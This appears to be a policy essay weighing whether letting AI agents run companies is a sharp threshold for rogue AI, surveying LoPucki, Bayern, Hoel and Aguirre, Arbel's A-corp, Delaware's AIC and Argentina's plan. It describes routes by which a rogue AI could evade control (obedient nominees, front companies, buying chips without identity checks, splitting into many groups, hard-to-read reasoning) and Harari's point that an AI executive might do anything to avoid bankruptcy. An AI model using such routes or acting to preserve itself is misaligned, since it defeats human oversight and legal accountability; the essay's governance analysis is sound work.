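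But an account-only agent already has all these advantages. It can't go to prison either, and it can copy itself without filing any papers. These points show why an AI might be more dangerous than a human running a company, but not what the AI gains from having the company.

LoPucki argues that incorporating gives software an identity it can use in legitimate business. Without a company, software could still shut down computers or collect a ransom in bitcoin, but it would need an identity to use the money in legitimate business. A false human identity is never safe, because the person either doesn't exist or might turn up and object, and business partners expect to meet the same person again. A company's identity is real, and it can send a different employee to each meeting without surprising anyone.

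The North Korean schemes give LoPucki's argument some support, since front companies helped the workers pass as domestic staff. But they also ran for years on false human names, so a false identity can last longer than the argument suggests.

Companies also have rights that have little to do with trade. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose almost any legal rights for AI and warn that companies run only by machines would be a step towards humans losing power. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, explains that companies have collected person-like rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI in charge of a company would inherit them all at once.

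Hoel and Aguirre's scenario of thousands of such companies depends on there being nobody to imprison. They also doubt that prosecutors could prove a case. A company's guilt usually depends on what its employees intended, and Markovic reports their point that an AI's intentions might be recorded somewhere in millions or billions of documents of its reasoning. Some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read.

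In June 2026 Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, wrote in the *Financial Times* that he would create a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would operate, with or without human shareholders. He compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which began an era of rapid economic growth. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that such companies could presumably own assets, sue people and pay for political campaigns. He argued that an AI chief executive might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, because it would be the equivalent of death, and that a country that gave AIs legal personhood risked becoming an "AI state", in which non-human corporations in effect ruled the people.

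The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought*, which recounts the exchange, shares Harari's concern but adds that ordinary corporations already pursue profit whatever the harm. The Dutch East India Company had human directors when it slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands for refusing to trade only with it. Human directors who could in theory be punished are therefore not much of a safeguard if nobody punishes them.

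Harari's point about bankruptcy also depends on the AI having nothing outside the company. If Larkspur LLC went bankrupt, a rogue AI with its own wallets would lose a useful tool and go back to being an account-only agent. The argument about prison is similarly weak, because a court can fine Larkspur but can neither jail nor fine an account-only agent. Hoel and Aguirre make a stronger argument about rights, since those are what a company adds, though Mr Hale, the nominee, already has the same rights himself.

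### The case for a small step

Bayern thinks an ownerless company gives software few new abilities, because an AI can already do a great deal lawfully with "a single willing collaborator". A collaborator like Hale could sign everything in his own name without registering a company.

A capable agent might not need Hale to buy computing power, its most important purchase. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, called for a treaty to stop the spread of AI that can copy itself and adapt in the wild. In the forum debate that followed, one participant thought that crime would be hard to stop, but that it would be relatively easy to stop an agent from paying for computing power. They also argued that an operation becomes easier to detect as it grows.

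Others replied that powerful chips are in homes, offices and data centres worldwide, and that many sellers hardly check who is buying. Even if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, some other country might keep looser ones to attract business. An agent that split its operation into dozens or hundreds of separate groups might survive a determined campaign against it, as some insurgents and hackers have. In this account, a front company is only one of several ways to get chips, and paying individuals to buy them is another.

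Nearly all of this is reasoning from general knowledge of the chip market and past insurgencies, and none of the participants tested what an AI could buy. The main exception is one participant's remark that they had rented three eight-chip machines the week before without being asked for identification. That shows a human could get 24 chips without an identity check in 2024, but not that an agent could get a thousand. The people who thought rogue agents would be hard to shut down didn't claim that much either, and they expected the agents to get far fewer chips than a well-funded company.

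The evidence is better on how little a company provides by itself. In a 2011 study that LoPucki describes, the political scientist J. C. Sharman emailed 54 firms that register companies for customers. Of the 45 that sent a usable reply, 17 were willing to register a company without independent proof of who he was, but only two would also arrange an anonymous bank account. In a later test, Sharman and others sent 7,462 requests to 3,773 firms in 181 countries, and almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification.

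LoPucki uses these results to show how easily an AI could hide behind a company. They also suggest that, without a credible human, it is much easier to get a company than a bank account for it. The tests are old, and American banks now have to identify the people behind a corporate customer, so the difference is probably larger today.

The strongest objection to the small-step view is that it holds only for small sums. The larger the purchase, the more Hale could gain by keeping it for himself, and the more carefully a seller will check a false name. Impersonation also never gives the agent a claim a court would enforce.

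### The case that companies make AI easier to govern

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal form makes an AI "legible to law" by giving victims a named target to sue and letting officials see what the company does and stop it. They write that if no American state offers such a form, the business will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Both have a stake in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez, as Delaware's Secretary of State, would help decide who took part.

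Arbel and colleagues make a more detailed argument based on two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each AI action to a responsible human, much as a bank connects a payment to a customer. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with consistent goals, so that a court can penalise the right one.

One argument for thick identification uses the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart, it could not deter the employee, the person best placed to prevent the killings. An AI agent's owner is often in Wal-Mart's position, because the owner can't predict or watch every decision the agent makes.

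Their A-corp, or algorithmic corporation, is meant to provide both. Its digital certificate supplies the thin kind by linking each act to the human owners. The thick kind is supposed to emerge in several steps:

1. The A-corp owns the money and computing power that its AI managers need for almost any goal.
2. The human owner gives the certificate to one AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs.
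3. An AI with different goals could waste or steal those assets, so the manager grants broad powers only to AIs that share its own.
4. A-corps that choose badly run out of money and close, so the survivors behave like single agents, which fines can deter.

Arbel and colleagues call the idea behind the first step the "resource constraint thesis". AI safety researchers usually treat the drive to acquire resources as a danger, since almost any goal gives an AI a reason to want more of them. In this argument, the same drive lets the law influence an AI by threatening its resources. But nobody has built an A-corp, so the steps remain predictions. The fourth step also takes time, and A-corps that eventually fail could do a lot of harm first.

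Two of the three, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, had already argued for giving AI systems economic rights like those of companies. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) lists what such rights involve: making contracts, owning property, suing and being sued. Markovic notes that the two think some rights for AI could make humans safer. An AI that can keep its lawful earnings would risk losing them by breaking the law.

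Milei also wants AI to have companies, but for economic reasons. He argues that useful AI has to act on its own judgement in unpredictable settings, which creates risks, so companies run by AI could not exist without limited liability. Argentina's bill is more cautious than his article. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

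Hoel objects to all these proposals, arguing that rights exist to free their holder from control, so giving them to an AI means losing control of it. An AI can also argue for more rights itself, while an ordinary company can do so only through people.

A simpler objection is that a rogue AI doesn't have to join the A-corp system. LoPucki worries that companies run by software would move abroad. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could require A-corp status at chokepoints, such as access to American markets and to computing power. They accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough. Their plan therefore depends partly on whether governments can control who buys computing power, which the forum debate left open. If they can, an agent outside the system will struggle and an A-corp becomes worth having, but otherwise a rogue AI can carry on without one.

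### Companies with an owner and companies without

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which kind of company each writer means.

| | A human owner who can overrule the AI | A nominee who obeys the AI | No human owner or manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mainly discusses it | Arbel and colleagues; Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez | Bayern, as the willing collaborator | LoPucki; Hoel and Aguirre |
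| Is the AI rogue? | No | Yes, if the nominee would never overrule it | Yes |
| Whom can a court punish? | The company, and the owner in some cases | The company and the nominee | The company, and any helpers who break the law |
| Who could take the company away from the AI without going to court? | The owner | The nominee | Nobody |

The law has long held owners responsible for what their systems do. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline, not its chatbot, responsible for what the chatbot told a customer, and made the airline pay. A company without an owner has nobody in the airline's position to hold responsible.

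Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, describe corporate personhood as a way to arrange liability between people. They argue that even where a river counts as a legal person, that person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. A company run by software on no one's behalf would not fit this account well, which may be why critics find it much more alarming than an ordinary company that uses a lot of software.

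Hoel and Aguirre object to Delaware's draft, even though it requires an owner, because the AI would exercise a company's rights from day to day. They would require every company to have an identifiable human with real control over it, and Arbel and colleagues also insist on identifiable human owners. The two groups disagree about how much control the owner should keep, a smaller difference than their papers' titles suggest.

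Few people publicly defend companies with nobody behind them. Bayern has favoured letting people experiment with them, and Milei's article leaves room for them. LoPucki thinks people would create them anyway, for reasons including terrorism, curiosity and avoiding liability. LoPucki also registered a Delaware corporation that had no board of directors and named an LLC as its manager. The state accepted the filing and, later, a tax report that listed no director. There was still a human behind the company, so this shows only that the state could not have told from its paperwork if there had been nobody.

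### Three tests for a sharp threshold

"A major change" and "a small step" are vague enough for both sides to be right. Incorporation would be a sharp threshold for a rogue AI if it passed all three of these tests:

- **Several abilities arrive together.** Registering the company gives the AI most of them within a short time, instead of one by one as the company earns trust.
- **They have no partial substitutes.** The AI couldn't get most of the benefit another way at a price it could afford.
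- **They are hard to reverse.** Officials and business partners can't quickly take them away again.

Turning 18 in the United States passes all three tests. A person generally gains the vote and the power to make binding contracts on the same day, can't borrow a vote from someone else, and can't become a minor again. Getting a driving licence does poorly on all three because it brings one main ability, buses and taxis can partly replace it, and the state can suspend it.

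The second test depends on what counts as a substitute. If an obedient human counts, the test is very hard to pass, because Hale can already do a lot for the AI without a company. If the AI has to manage without a human, there are far fewer substitutes, but the first test becomes harder because a bank won't open an account for the company without a human.

On the third, LoPucki fears that companies run by software could use their profits and political rights to fight any attempt to ban them. The record of ownership reform is mixed. LoPucki cites a 2016 estimate that a bill requiring companies to disclose their owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress enacted a version, the Corporate Transparency Act, less than five years later, so reform was easier than it looked. FinCEN then exempted American companies from reporting, so the reform was also easy to undo, even without lobbying by AI.

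### What would settle the argument

Bayern's view depends on nominees staying obedient when the sums get large. Prosecutors and banks hold records that could help test this, because they cover shell companies whose nominees kept following orders, took the money or went to the police. If nominees holding $5 million betrayed their principals no more often than nominees holding $50,000, an AI would gain little from a company that didn't need a nominee. Kejia Wang stayed loyal to the North Koreans, but most of the money moved on quickly, so his case is weak evidence of how nominees behave when they hold large balances.

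A court ruling that upheld an LLC with no members and software in charge would also matter, because an AI would then need a human only at the start. Researchers could use Sharman's method to test how banks would respond, openly telling them that an AI agent controls a company and recording how many would still open an account. If almost none would, an ownerless company would remain mostly a shell, even if courts upheld it.

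**Does legitimacy matter more at large scale?** Both LoPucki and the small-step camp could be right if false names are enough for a few dozen chips and useless for a thousand. In the forum debate, one participant roughly estimated that a very large model could run across 20 eight-chip machines joined by an ordinary data centre connection, using perhaps 20% to 25% of the chips' capacity. The participant called the idea borderline and had reconstructed the sums from old notes. At the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier, the 160 chips would cost about $350,000 a month. If the estimate is right, an agent with that much money could run such a model without one big linked cluster, though it would still need one to train it.

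Researchers could ask hosting firms for quotes on 8, 80 and 800 chips and note the order size at which each firm demanded company documents. If most firms asked at 80, a company would matter for any ambitious agent. If few asked even at 800, the small-step view would hold for orders so large that very few rogue AIs could pay for them.

Researchers disagree partly about whether a company's visibility outweighs the protection it offers. A company leaves a trail of names and addresses, but it also gives an AI property that a court will defend and a formal process before the company can be dissolved. Comparing Erick Prince's scheme with Matthew Knoot's can't show which matters more, because the two differed in too many other ways.

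A better study would take every case that banks reported as suspicious, including those that never led to charges, and compare how long operations with and without companies lasted after the first report. If those with companies ended sooner, the paper trail a company leaves would matter more than the protection it gives, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez would have a point even about AIs that never wanted to be visible. Delaware's trial couldn't show this, because it would admit only applicants who volunteered to be watched.
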